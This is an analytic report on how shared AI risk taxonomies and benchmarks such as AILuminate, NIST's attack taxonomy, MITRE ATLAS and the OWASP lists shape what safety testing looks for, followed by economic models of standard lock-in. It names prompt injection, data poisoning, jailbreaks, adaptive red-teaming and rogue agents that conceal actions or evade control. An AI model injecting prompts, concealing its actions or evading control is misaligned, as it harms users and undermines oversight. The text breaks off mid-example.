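# How early standardization of AI risk taxonomies shapes what safety testing looks for

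## How a list of risks becomes a safety test

A risk taxonomy is a structured list of harms, failures or attacks, each with a name and a definition. Companies, standards bodies and government agencies write these lists for artificial intelligence, and safety testers often work from them, preparing a batch of test questions for each entry. When laboratories share a list, they can compare results, and accident reports from different places can go into one database. It is less clear what happens to failures that are not on the list, particularly when testers agree on it early, while researchers are still finding out how AI systems fail.

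A shared list of risks raises two worries that are easily confused. The first, narrowing, is that the list draws search effort away from failures that are not on it. The second, lock-in, is that once many people use a list, it persists because leaving it is difficult or needs coordination, even where a better one is available. Either can happen without the other. If a committee rewrote its list every January and every tester then tested only what was on it, there would be narrowing without lock-in. A list could also stay unchanged for twenty years among testers who treat it as a minimum and spend most of their time looking for other failures, in which case lock-in would do little damage to the search.

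Each entry in a risk taxonomy is a hazard category, and its definition sets what it covers. An attack taxonomy is a risk taxonomy that sorts what adversaries do to a system, such as corrupting its training data, rather than the resulting harms. A list becomes a standard when many parties follow it. The standard is formal if an official body issued it and de facto if people simply adopted it. A safety test is any planned attempt to find harmful behaviour in an AI system. Benchmarks are the most rigid kind, giving every system the same fixed set of test items and applying the same scoring rule. In red teaming, people or other AI systems try to make a system fail, with or without assigned categories. Testing is open-ended when the search does not start from a fixed set of categories.

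### From category to grade

AILuminate, a benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, is a good example because its makers have published much of how it works. MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for the MLPerf speed benchmarks, launched it in December 2024 after building it with help from the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that develops testing tools. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) quotes MLCommons president Peter Mattson, who argued that AI models, like cars and planes, "require industry-standard testing".

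The first step is to list the risks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve hazard categories. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five are nonphysical: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy. The paper classes the other two, sexual content and specialised advice (on elections, money, health or law), as contextual because the same content can be harmless in one product and harmful in another.

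AILuminate openly leaves out environmental impact, which its developers consider untestable, and social bias. MLCommons explains in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that it excluded bias because the benchmark judges one question and one answer at a time, while bias needs a longer context or repeated interactions to show. For example, it might take a thousand stories in which the nurse is a woman to show bias, since one proves very little. When version 1.0 came out, MLCommons was already supporting a study of gender stereotypes that used pairs of prompts differing only in gender. So a known risk can be missing from a list because it doesn't suit the test's format.

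Once a risk has its own category, the category's definition determines what counts as a failure, so a test can cover a subject and still miss failures in it. Under AILuminate's privacy category, an answer may contain publicly available information about a person. It fails if it contains sensitive, non-public information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security, such as a home address, login credentials or a bank account number. This rule applies only to the text of the answer. If an assistant forwards a user's medical letter to the wrong colleague and then reports "Done", its answer doesn't break the rule, although most people would call the episode a privacy failure. The definition of specialised advice leaves out even more. An answer passes if it carries a suitable disclaimer. Under the guidance, annotators (the people who label answers as acceptable or not)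 should ignore whether the advice is true, so a wrong dosage can pass if it comes with a line about consulting a doctor.

MLCommons hired three main suppliers to write the test prompts and required them to spread the prompts evenly over the hazards. This produced 24,000 prompts in English, half for practice and half for the official test, with 1,000 per category in each half. The suppliers wrote for two imagined users, a naive one who asks for harmful material outright and a more knowledgeable one who tries a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Suppliers have no reason to look for a failure that has no category, so it gets no prompts and can surface only by accident, in an answer to a question about something else.

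The prompts also don't simulate expert attackers, a gap unrelated to the hazard list. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which PRISM Eval, a French company, adjusted its prompts in response to what worked and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A fixed set of prompts would miss many of the failures this method finds, even if they all belonged to listed categories.

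In the fourth step, a group of AI models labels each answer as violating or nonviolating. MLCommons trained some of these models on sample answers labeled by three human raters, using the majority label. Raters were instructed to follow the written policies strictly, regardless of their personal views, so that different raters would reach the same verdict. An answer that breaks the rules of any category counts as a violation, even if the prompt belonged to a different category. But a rater who finds an answer alarming for a reason that no category covers is supposed to mark it nonviolating. Following the written policies strictly makes results comparable, but it also leaves out the rater's concern, so it would be hard to keep the results comparable without losing such observations.

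The last step turns labels into a grade. A system's score is the percentage of its answers that violate the policies:

S = (unsafe answers ÷ all answers) × 100%

MLCommons then divides S by the score of a reference system. The reference score is the worse score of the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". "Excellent" depends only on the system's own score and requires that at most 0.1% of its answers be unsafe.

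A failure that fits no category adds nothing to either number in the fraction. In an invented example, a chatbot and the reference each give 120 unsafe answers to the 12,000 official prompts. Both score 1%, so the ratio is 1 and the chatbot gets a "Good". Now suppose a thirteenth category adds 1,000 prompts, on which the chatbot fails 100 times and the reference 10 times. The chatbot's score rises to about 1.7% while the reference stays at 1%, and the grade drops to "Fair", even though the chatbot is exactly as safe as before.

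If the reference had also failed 100 times on the new prompts, the ratio would have stayed at 1 and the grade would still have been "Good". A relative grade can hide a weakness that all systems share, even after that weakness is added to the list, and a reader would have to look at the raw percentage to see it.

### Three ways to use a list

The same list of risks can serve as a shared vocabulary, a closed list of what testers must cover, or the basis of a pass mark, and each use constrains testers differently.

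*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a draft taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that aims at "establishing a common language". It arranges attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Such a vocabulary affects how testers write up what they find, though it doesn't limit what they look for. A failure with a standard name is easy to report and to count alongside other people's reports, while one without a name may end up under "other" or the nearest heading.

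A closed list affects what gets tested. Anyone who wants an official AILuminate result has to run every prompt in the benchmark and, according to MLCommons, cannot add their own tests. They can still test for other things separately, but staff time and money are limited, and the required tests take priority.

Once the test has a pass mark, the list starts to affect what developers fix. MLCommons describes "Good" as the minimum acceptable level of safety for a general-purpose chatbot, given the present state of the art. Ghosh and colleagues designed the overall grade for non-technical people making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release or buy a system. They also expect developers to use the grades for individual hazards to decide what most needs improvement. A developer with a "Fair" in defamation knows what to work on next, but fixing an unlisted failure will not change any grade.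 MLCommons warns against relying on AILuminate alone, but a buyer comparing two products by their grades has no easy way to act on that warning.

### A list written ahead of its tests

AILuminate's privacy category covers what a chatbot puts in its answers. AI agents, which read a user's email, make bookings and operate other software, can leak information in other ways. On 1 October 2026, MLCommons published a first draft of an Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft sorts the ways agents can mishandle personal information into 25 risks in five domains, and adds a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the resulting harm. MLCommons made the new list because agents "can compromise privacy even when their direct responses are secure", as in the case of the misdirected medical letter.

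The benchmarks for this list do not exist yet, and MLCommons is aiming for 2027. If it follows the AILuminate pattern, suppliers will write test items for each entry that survives the draft stage, so the categories will largely determine what gets tested before anyone runs a test. MLCommons has worked in this order before. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024), which describes AILuminate's predecessor, defined 13 hazard categories but had tests for only seven.

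For both narrowing and lock-in, standardization is early if the categories become fixed while people are still discovering new kinds of failure. The date itself matters little, so a list of the ways a bridge can collapse would not be early in this sense even if someone wrote it tomorrow.

Agent privacy seems to be at an early stage by this measure. In June 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) published a joint test of data leakage by agents. They used five risk types of their own, including whether an agent considers who will see the information. None of the three agents completed all twelve tasks both correctly and safely. The same month, *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for assistants in group conversations, where one reply can expose a user's health records to a dozen colleagues. It found that existing defences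 gave only partial protection and did not solve the assistant's difficulty in keeping track of the different parties. On 5 October, four days after the MLCommons draft, Google Research published a workshop report, *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*. According to a Korean-language summary, *Google이 공개한 AI 에이전트 프라이버시와 보안의 51가지 이슈에 대한 워크숍 보고서* (2026), the report contains 51 open problems and no finished solutions.

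Rijo notes that the MLCommons draft builds on the legal scholar Daniel Solove's Taxonomy of Privacy and on existing NIST frameworks. The kinds of harm people suffer when private information gets out probably change slowly. The ways an agent can cause those harms are newer, and that part of a 2026 list seems most likely to become outdated. The list is still a draft and MLCommons has asked for comments, so the categories are not fixed yet.

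### What would count as evidence

Showing that a shared risk list narrows testing requires comparing what testers find with the list to what they would have found without it. Much of the evidence that first comes to mind does not make that comparison. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) cites VentureBeat surveys in which roughly 42% to 52% of companies that test before release had, within the past year, shipped an AI agent or feature that passed internal tests and later failed in use. But in one of Kota's examples, the data-use setting required by the checklist exists, yet a user's opt-out fails to reach a later training job. Testing missed this failure even though the checklist had an entry for the problem. Unless someone records whether each missed failure had a category on the list, figures like these cannot show whether the list or the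 testing was at fault.

An experiment could better test whether a list of risks narrows what testers find. One group of testers would get a list and another would not, both would work the same number of hours, and researchers would count the failures each group found that were not on the list. If the group with the list found fewer, that would support narrowing, while finding as many or more would count against it. The second result could happen because a list might help testers get through the familiar harms quickly and leave them time for stranger ones, while testers without a list might all try the same few questions about bombs. Counting the listed failures would also be useful, because a list could lead testers to find fewer unlisted failures but more failures overall.

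Outside the laboratory, the strongest evidence that a risk list narrows testing would be real accidents that fit no category at the time, especially if open-ended testing had already found the same problem. If nearly all serious accidents fell into listed categories, the list might narrow testing without it mattering much. Surveys of published tests could also help if they compare tests from before and after a list appeared. A survey of tests from a single date can show that they concentrate on a few harms, but not whether the list caused this or reflected what testers already cared about.

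Evidence of lock-in has to show that users know about a better alternative and still do not adopt it, since a list may also last because it is good. The installed base, meaning the users, data, tools and rules already tied to the standard, could hold them back. So could the switching cost, which is what an adopter loses by moving, such as the ability to compare new results with old ones. A crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy to those of another, can reduce that loss where the categories match reasonably well.

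AILuminate's short history offers a little evidence on both sides of whether a taxonomy becomes hard to change. Its list went from 13 categories to 12 between April and December 2024, so MLCommons could clearly still change it then. Since then, other tests and tools have begun to build on the list. MLCommons's draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a system's safeguards, uses the same hazard taxonomy. Akka's *Hazard reference*, the documentation for a software company's testing tool, lists AILuminate as the primary taxonomy for tagging its rules and test cases. MLCommons does require anyone who publishes results from a retired version of the benchmark to label them obsolete. This makes it harder to keep advertising an old grade, but it doesn't oblige a company that has copied the categories into its own software to update them.

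Users' response to a revision they agree is an improvement would settle whether the benchmark's old categories are locked in. If they moved to it within a release or two, the case for lock-in would be weak, at least for this benchmark. If they kept the old categories so that they could compare this year's scores with last year's, that would be very direct evidence of lock-in.

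## The AI risk lists in use in 2026 and how far they agree

The number of AI risk lists is growing. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) says the AI Risk Repository of 2024 collected 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks in the repository. Judging by those numbers, the lists seem further from agreement than they were two years ago.

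But the totals exaggerate the disagreement. The repository, which researchers at MIT maintain, keeps each source's own wording, so the same risk can appear as several entries, as *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out. Some of the 74 frameworks also matter more to testers than others. The computer security literature has converged on "a small set of authoritative threat catalogs", mainly from the organisations OWASP and MITRE, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026).

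The lists that matter most to testers fall into three kinds, covering attacks on AI systems, catastrophes that AI might cause, and harmful content in a chatbot's answers. Lists of the same kind agree a good deal but barely overlap with lists of the other kinds.

### Attacks on AI systems

NIST's taxonomy is the nearest thing to an official American list of attacks. Hamin and four co-authors released the current draft, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026, and NIST is taking comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on AI agents and has a separate index of attacks on them (NIST, 2026). The final 2025 edition, by Apostol Vassilev with Hamin and four others, is voluntary guidance, and the draft is not binding either.

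The 2025 edition sorts attacks on generative AI mainly by the attacker's goal: making the system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private information or misusing the system. Each attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.018 for prompt injection, in which someone's input makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend. Prompt injection appears under all four goals because it can serve any of them. The taxonomy does not cover failures without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy.

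MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, organises its ATLAS catalogue by tactics (an attacker's intermediate aims) and techniques (the means of achieving them). The November 2025 version had 16 tactics and 84 techniques. ATLAS has no legal force either, but it changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. A project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

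The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticised ATLAS for gaps in its coverage of content safety, attacks that combine text with images or sound, and the coordination of agents. It also objected that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and leaves out forward-looking scenarios. MITRE's recent additions do cover agents. Monthly releases can't fully answer the objection about documented attacks, because they add known attacks sooner but still leave out those that nobody has documented.

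The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, publishes much shorter lists for people who build software. The 2026 edition of its top ten for applications that use large language models (LLMs) came out in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists them in order as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. Every name except hidden context exposure, which replaced "system prompt leakage", was already on the 2025 list.

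The order changed more than the contents. Excessive agency, where a system has more permissions or autonomy than its job needs, rose from sixth to third, and unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth. For this edition OWASP compared practitioners' rankings with thousands of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the same reasoning could be used to keep almost any entry that practitioners favour, since a lack of incidents would count as evidence of good defences.

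OWASP published a separate top ten for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of its entries to a known incident, such as the use of hidden prompts to steal data through an office assistant. Most entries describe attacks, but the last, "Rogue Agents", covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, which can occur without an attacker. NIST's 2025 taxonomy has no category for an agent that goes wrong by itself.

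Where OWASP and ATLAS cover the same ground, they often divide it differently. *From Models to Services* (2026), a study of security for models that companies rent out over the internet, matches up their entries. OWASP's "unbounded consumption" includes both running up a victim's bill and copying a model by querying it repeatedly. ATLAS has separate techniques for denial of service, cost harvesting and theft through the model's query interface. Covering "one category" can therefore mean testing for one kind of attack or three, depending on the list. The study also provides a small piece of evidence against the idea that lists steer effort. None of the defences it examined addresses this kind of resource abuse, although OWASP, ATLAS and a third list, from the Cloud Security Alliance, all include it.

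### Catastrophic risks

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks that its signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the Code is a way to show that they have done so.

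California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its list into the definition of a catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
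- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage these risks, but it doesn't prescribe the tests. It also leaves out some cyberattacks that the EU Code includes. If a criminal gang directs a model through every step of an attack on a power grid, the attack would be cyber offence under the Code but falls outside the California definition because it has human oversight.

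New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed it with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and later amended it to follow California's definition closely. This is one of the clearest cases of convergence in the field, and it happened because New York borrowed California's text.

The leading laboratories have written their own lists of capabilities that would require them to add safeguards. In the versions current at the end of 2025, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic had formal thresholds for weapons and for AI that does AI research, and monitored cyber capability without setting a threshold. Google DeepMind's framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and took a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. The companies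 can change these lists, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change.

US agencies have also begun to define loss of control as a kind of incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary document from NIST, NSA and CISA, uses the term "SI control incident" for significant actions that agents take without instruction and that compromise their operator's limits.

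### Harmful content

AILuminate's twelve hazard categories are the best-developed shared list of content harms, but using them is voluntary. Organisations that build their own chatbots often need something different. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes the list that Singapore's government technology agency made for its own applications. Its three main categories are undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. AILuminate has no general category for political content, which matters for a government chatbot because appearing to favour a party could damage trust in the civil service.

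Goh and colleagues give another example of why such lists differ. A maker of aircraft parts might care little about hateful content and a great deal about invented technical specifications, while a company offering a virtual companion might have the opposite priorities. Some disagreement between lists about content harms therefore reflects differences between products, and full agreement would make the tests worse.

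### What ties users to a list

Software is one thing that ties developers to an existing list. In 2024 Meta trained Llama Guard 3, a free classifier that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs, to recognise the 13 hazard categories in MLCommons's first list, plus one for the abuse of tools that run code. MLCommons then folded elections into specialised advice. When Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, four months after that revision, elections still had their own category. Four months is little time to relabel data and retrain a model, so this is better evidence that switching lists takes time and work than that developers are locked in. Sharing a list also affects safety. A developer who filters with Llama Guard and tests with AILuminate uses nearly the same categories for both, so a harm missing from both lists would get past the filter and the test.

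MITRE is building a similar connection. According to Cunningham and Dotter, it plans to release code that imitates attacks from ATLAS and to integrate that code into Caldera, its tool for simulating attacks. A security team that uses this code in its exercises will have to replace those exercises if it switches to another list.

Each company or researcher that adopts a risk list also gives others slightly more reason to use it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that products from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft now refer to or embed an earlier OWASP taxonomy of threats to agents. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a study of web security, gives "industry-wide adoption" as one reason for using the OWASP list, alongside its coverage and the community's validation of it.

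Old editions can also stay in use for mundane reasons. OWASP's 2025 codes follow its ranking, so LLM06 is excessive agency and LLM10 is unbounded consumption. The August 2026 edition moved those risks to third and sixth place. *From Models to Services* appeared that November and still uses the 2025 codes, but that part of the paper may have been written before August. Anyone who counts papers by code will have to check which edition each one used.

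Definitions written into law are the hardest to change, because only a legislature can amend them. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. Law can also shape lists that no statute mentions. Goh and colleagues advise organisations to base their definitions on existing law where possible, for instance by matching "hateful content" to the groups that national anti-discrimination law protects. This makes a list easier to defend, but it also carries the law's omissions into the list.

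Crosswalks loosen some of these ties. OWASP (2026) has expanded the mappings from its LLM list to NIST, ATLAS and CWE, a long-established catalogue of software weaknesses, and has published a crosswalk to other security and compliance frameworks. Such mappings are less reliable between different kinds of document than between two lists of attacks. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It argues that having so many crosswalks tempts people to treat the three as interchangeable, although the Act sets out legal duties, the NIST framework a way of managing risk, and the ISO standard how an organisation should govern its AI.

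### The dispute over common standards

NIST wants a "common language" because it intends the taxonomy to inform other standards and practice guides, which are hard to combine if each uses its own terms. OpenAI made a broader proposal in September 2026, while the United States and China were discussing how to notify each other of serious AI incidents. *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company wants shared global measures for classifying incidents, and for tracking, reporting and responding to alignment problems. These measures would cover incidents in testing as well as after release. OpenAI also wants AI safety institutes around the world to help set standards through the US government's own centre.

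The institutes also have an interest in comparable results, which are the main benefit for governments that hope to rely on each other's findings. Nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of the institutes in November 2024, and its members have run joint tests to find out where their methods give different results.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) proposes its taxonomy as a common vocabulary, a "definitive" checklist that auditors could use to judge completeness, and a structured scope for red teaming in place of ad hoc testing. The paper's own results suggest some caution about relying on such a checklist. Academic work, it finds, favours novel attacks, while misuse and unreliable outputs dominate the problems that organisations actually have. A checklist drawn only from the academic literature would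 have had the wrong emphasis, and an auditor could not have detected this from the checklist itself.

The doubters mostly object to the timing. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *We Need a Science of Evals* (2024) that methods for testing AI were too immature for the high-stakes decisions people were starting to base on them. It was concerned more with how to measure failures than with which ones to name, so its argument applies more to pass marks than to shared terms. For similar reasons, Vassilev, Hamin and their co-authors offered their 2025 terminology as a starting point and did not intend it to be exhaustive.

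Goh and colleagues take the perspective of an organisation releasing a chatbot. They advise limiting a taxonomy to "concrete, present-day harms" because, they argue, abstract concerns such as existential risk offer little practical guidance, whereas a chatbot that gives unqualified medical advice can hurt someone today. They would also split a category only if its parts need different remedies. This approach is sensible for a team with one application and a few weeks to test it, and they say such tests should add to the evaluations done by the developers of the underlying models. It would be risky as a rule for a shared standard, because present-day harms are the ones people have already noticed, and if every tester looked only for those, nobody would be looking for new ones.

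Both sides could accept a common vocabulary now if people can add to it. They disagree about whether to base checklists and pass marks on it before testers know roughly what it should include. Nobody in this debate has measured how much is still missing, so each side is relying on its impression of how fast new failures appear.

### Where the lists agree

The table below shows which harms and attacks have their own entries. The NIST part uses the 2025 edition, the OWASP column combines the LLM and agent lists, and the EU column counts only the four named risks.

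| Harm or attack | NIST and ATLAS | OWASP | EU Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Laboratory frameworks (2025) | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Poisoned data or models | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Overloading a system or running up its costs | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Leaks of private information | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
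| Weapons of mass destruction | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks using AI | Partly | No | Yes | Only without human oversight | Most | Partly |
| Loss of control | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | No |
| Manipulation of people | No | Partly | Yes | No | Some | No |
| AI that speeds up AI research | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| False or misleading answers | No | Yes | No | No | No | Only some advice |
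| Hateful or sexual content | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Social bias | No | No | No | No | No | No |

No single harm appears in every list. Cyberattacks, in one form or another, appear in the most lists, followed by weapons and loss of control. These are the lists testers are most likely to use, and none has a category for social bias, although *Who Sees the Risk?* notes that a well-known research taxonomy from 2022 already included discrimination.

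Harms to the organisation that uses AI may be another gap. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compares its own 15 categories of workplace risk with ten established classifications. Operational failures are absent from eight of the ten and strategic failures from seven, and none of the ten fully matches either category. People who propose a new taxonomy have an incentive to find that the old ones fall short, and the result depends on how they drew their categories. But differences in wording alone are unlikely to explain why a category is missing from seven or eight of ten lists.

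The lists agree most on types of attack. The security lists share most of their main entries, though they divide them differently. But the lists are not independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence that the entries are the right ones. Vassilev and Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote NIST's 2025 edition, also sat on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's list for agents. If this small community overlooks a type of attack, several lists are likely to omit it.

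The lists agree more on which catastrophic risks to cover than on where to set the limits. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control recur in law and in company policy, and the two American states now define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. The lists still differ on manipulation and automated AI research. For content harms, other lists borrow from and adapt one prominent list, and this looser agreement is probably healthier.

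Vocabulary has converged least, although most advocates of standards want agreement on it first. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) examined 13 foundational documents and found that all of them refer to "risk management" but define it inconsistently, which the study attributes to the idea's still unsettled boundaries. In Europe, the official standards meant to help interpret the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are late. Golpayegani and colleagues found that the full list of these standards was still unpublished after its deadline, so they worked from the most likely ISO candidates. US federal agencies now even call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while nearly everyone else calls it AI.

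## Economic models of early standards and lock-in

Since the 1980s economists have modelled how people settle on one standard and why they may keep it after a better one appears. They had telephones, computers and video recorders in mind, but a laboratory choosing a risk taxonomy faces much the same decision as someone choosing a video recorder. It can take the one that suits it best or the one that everyone else uses. The models deal with lock-in but offer little on narrowing, because they take the quality of each standard as given and leave out what its users fail to notice.

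### Network effects

A product has network effects if each user gets more out of it when more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes several sources of them. Telephones have a direct effect, since more subscribers means more people to call. Computers have an indirect one, since a popular computer attracts more software. A common make of car is also easier to repair, because more mechanics know it.

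Risk lists have similar network effects. The direct benefit is that a laboratory reporting its results under a widely used list can compare them with other laboratories' results. The indirect benefit comes from tools that developers build around the list, such as Meta's Llama Guard filters. Laboratories can also more easily find annotators and auditors who already know the definitions.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a product is worth r + v(y) to a user, where r is the user's basic valuation, y is the number of people the user expects in the network, and v(y) is the extra value those people bring. As the network grows, v rises at a decreasing rate. For risk taxonomies, it probably flattens early. A developer may care a great deal about comparing its chatbot with ten rivals but hardly at all about adding a two-hundredth.

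Users choose before they know how large each network will become, so their expectations can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects list A to dominate, everyone has a reason to pick it, and it dominates. List B could have dominated in the same way if users had expected it to. In the model, this ambiguity disappears when all the products are compatible, because there is only one network to join.

Most risk lists are free, so comparing them to products is slightly inexact. A railway gauge may be a closer comparison. The economic history article *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge is a technique rather than a product, and that it becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting railways use it.

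### How a small lead decides the contest

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) set out an early version of a model that became famous when he published it in 1989. Two standards, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time. Each newcomer picks whichever standard has the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it for good. Half the newcomers prefer A and half prefer B, and both types gain from every earlier user of the standard they choose. An outside observer knows everything except the order in which the two types arrive, which looks like a series of coin tosses.

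Suppose the newcomers are companies choosing a risk list. Chatbot makers prefer list A, which covers harmful answers, and agent developers prefer list B, which covers attacks. Each type values its favourite 4 units more than the other list, and each earlier user of a list adds 1 unit. If A has n(A) earlier users and B has n(B), the payoffs are:

| | Choose list A | Choose list B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot maker | 4 + n(A) | n(B) |
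| Agent developer | n(A) | 4 + n(B) |

An agent developer will therefore choose A only if A leads by more than 4 users. In general, this threshold is the strength of the preference divided by the value of one more user, here 4 ÷ 1.

As long as neither list leads by more than 4, every company follows its own preference and the lead drifts up and down at random. Once A is 5 ahead, the next agent developer would give up 4 units of fit to gain 5 of comparability, so it chooses A as well. That raises the lead to 6, which makes A even more attractive to the next agent developer, and from then on every company picks A.

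The two types are equally common, so each list has a 50% chance of winning. The contest ends when one list leads by 5, which takes 25 newcomers on average, because the square of the lead grows by an average of 1 with each arrival and must reach 25. From a lead of 2, for example, the next lead is either 1 or 3, and the squares of those numbers average 5, one more than the square of 2. Individual runs vary a lot. In one run in 16, the first five newcomers all have the same preference and the contest ends there, while in about one in ten it is still undecided after 50 newcomers.

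That average assumes that a company sticks with its favourite when the payoffs are equal, which happens at a lead of exactly 4. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a restatement of the 1989 version, breaks such ties at random, which would lower the average to about 20.

The earliest arrivals strongly affect which list wins. The first newcomer shifts the odds from 50–50 to 60–40, and a list that gets three ahead has an 80% chance of winning. Arthur compared this with cases in which extra users add nothing to a technology or make it less attractive. In those cases, chance averages out and each of the two technologies ends up with half the market. When extra users add value, someone who knows every preference and payoff can predict that one standard will take over, but not which one.

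How soon one list wins depends heavily on the size of the network benefit. If each earlier user adds only half a unit, a list needs a lead of 9 users to win, and the contest lasts 81 newcomers on average. If each adds a tenth of a unit, the list needs a lead of 41, which takes an average of 1,681 newcomers. A contest among a few dozen laboratories would then almost certainly leave both lists in use. Arthur also noted that two technologies can share a market if their gains from adoption level off. If comparability could never be worth more than 3 units, no agent developer would give up 4 units of fit to get it. It therefore matters whether the benefit of a shared risk list levels off after the first ten or so users, which nobody seems to have measured.

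### When the losing list would have been better

In the worked example the winner is no worse than the loser, so little is lost. The case is more troubling when one standard would improve faster with use. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, retell an example from the 1989 article in which all the adopters are alike. Standard A gives the first adopter a payoff of 10 and B gives 4, but B's payoff rises more quickly as people adopt it. If everyone's payoff depends on the final number of users, B becomes the better choice after 30 adoptions. If each adopter's payoff is fixed at the time of adoption, B becomes the better choice after 50.

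The first adopter chooses A because its payoff is 10 and B's is only 4. This choice raises A's payoff a little and leaves B's at 4. The next adopter therefore has even more reason to choose A, and B never gets the users who would have made it better.

Something like this could happen with risk lists. A short list of harmful subjects is easy to apply to a chatbot's answers straight away. A list that sorts failures by how an agent went wrong may need hundreds of incident reports before its definitions work well, but it could then be more useful. If each laboratory compares only how useful the two lists are today, it will choose the short one every time.

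The two-type example also shows that the longer A's lead, the more B must improve to overcome it. Suppose A has just won with a lead of 5, and someone then improves B. Agent developers will return to B and reopen the contest if the improvement is worth just slightly more than 1 unit. If A's lead has grown to 30, the improvement must be worth more than 26 units to attract even them. Arthur drew the related policy lesson that small subsidies do nothing for a standard that has already lost, while large ones can drive out the winner instead of restoring a balance.

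But a large lead does not by itself mean that users have made a mistake, because the benefits of thirty extra users may outweigh an improvement worth 6 units.

### Moving too late or too soon

Newcomers in that model look only at past adoptions. In practice, a laboratory also considers what others will do next, which can lead a whole group to keep an old standard for too long or abandon it too quickly. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, called these errors excess inertia and excess momentum. Inertia can arise because the first to switch bear most of the disadvantage of temporary incompatibility. Momentum can arise because those who switch don't bear the harm to users left on the old standard.

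Both can happen with the same two lists. In a hypothetical group of 100 laboratories, 20 already use an old list and cannot change, while 80 have yet to choose between it and a new one. Each laboratory gets 0.1 units of comparability for every user of its own list, including itself. If all 80 newcomers join the old list, every laboratory gets 10 units. If they all choose the new list, they each get 8 units plus whatever the better categories are worth to them, while the 20 old users each get 2 units instead of 10.

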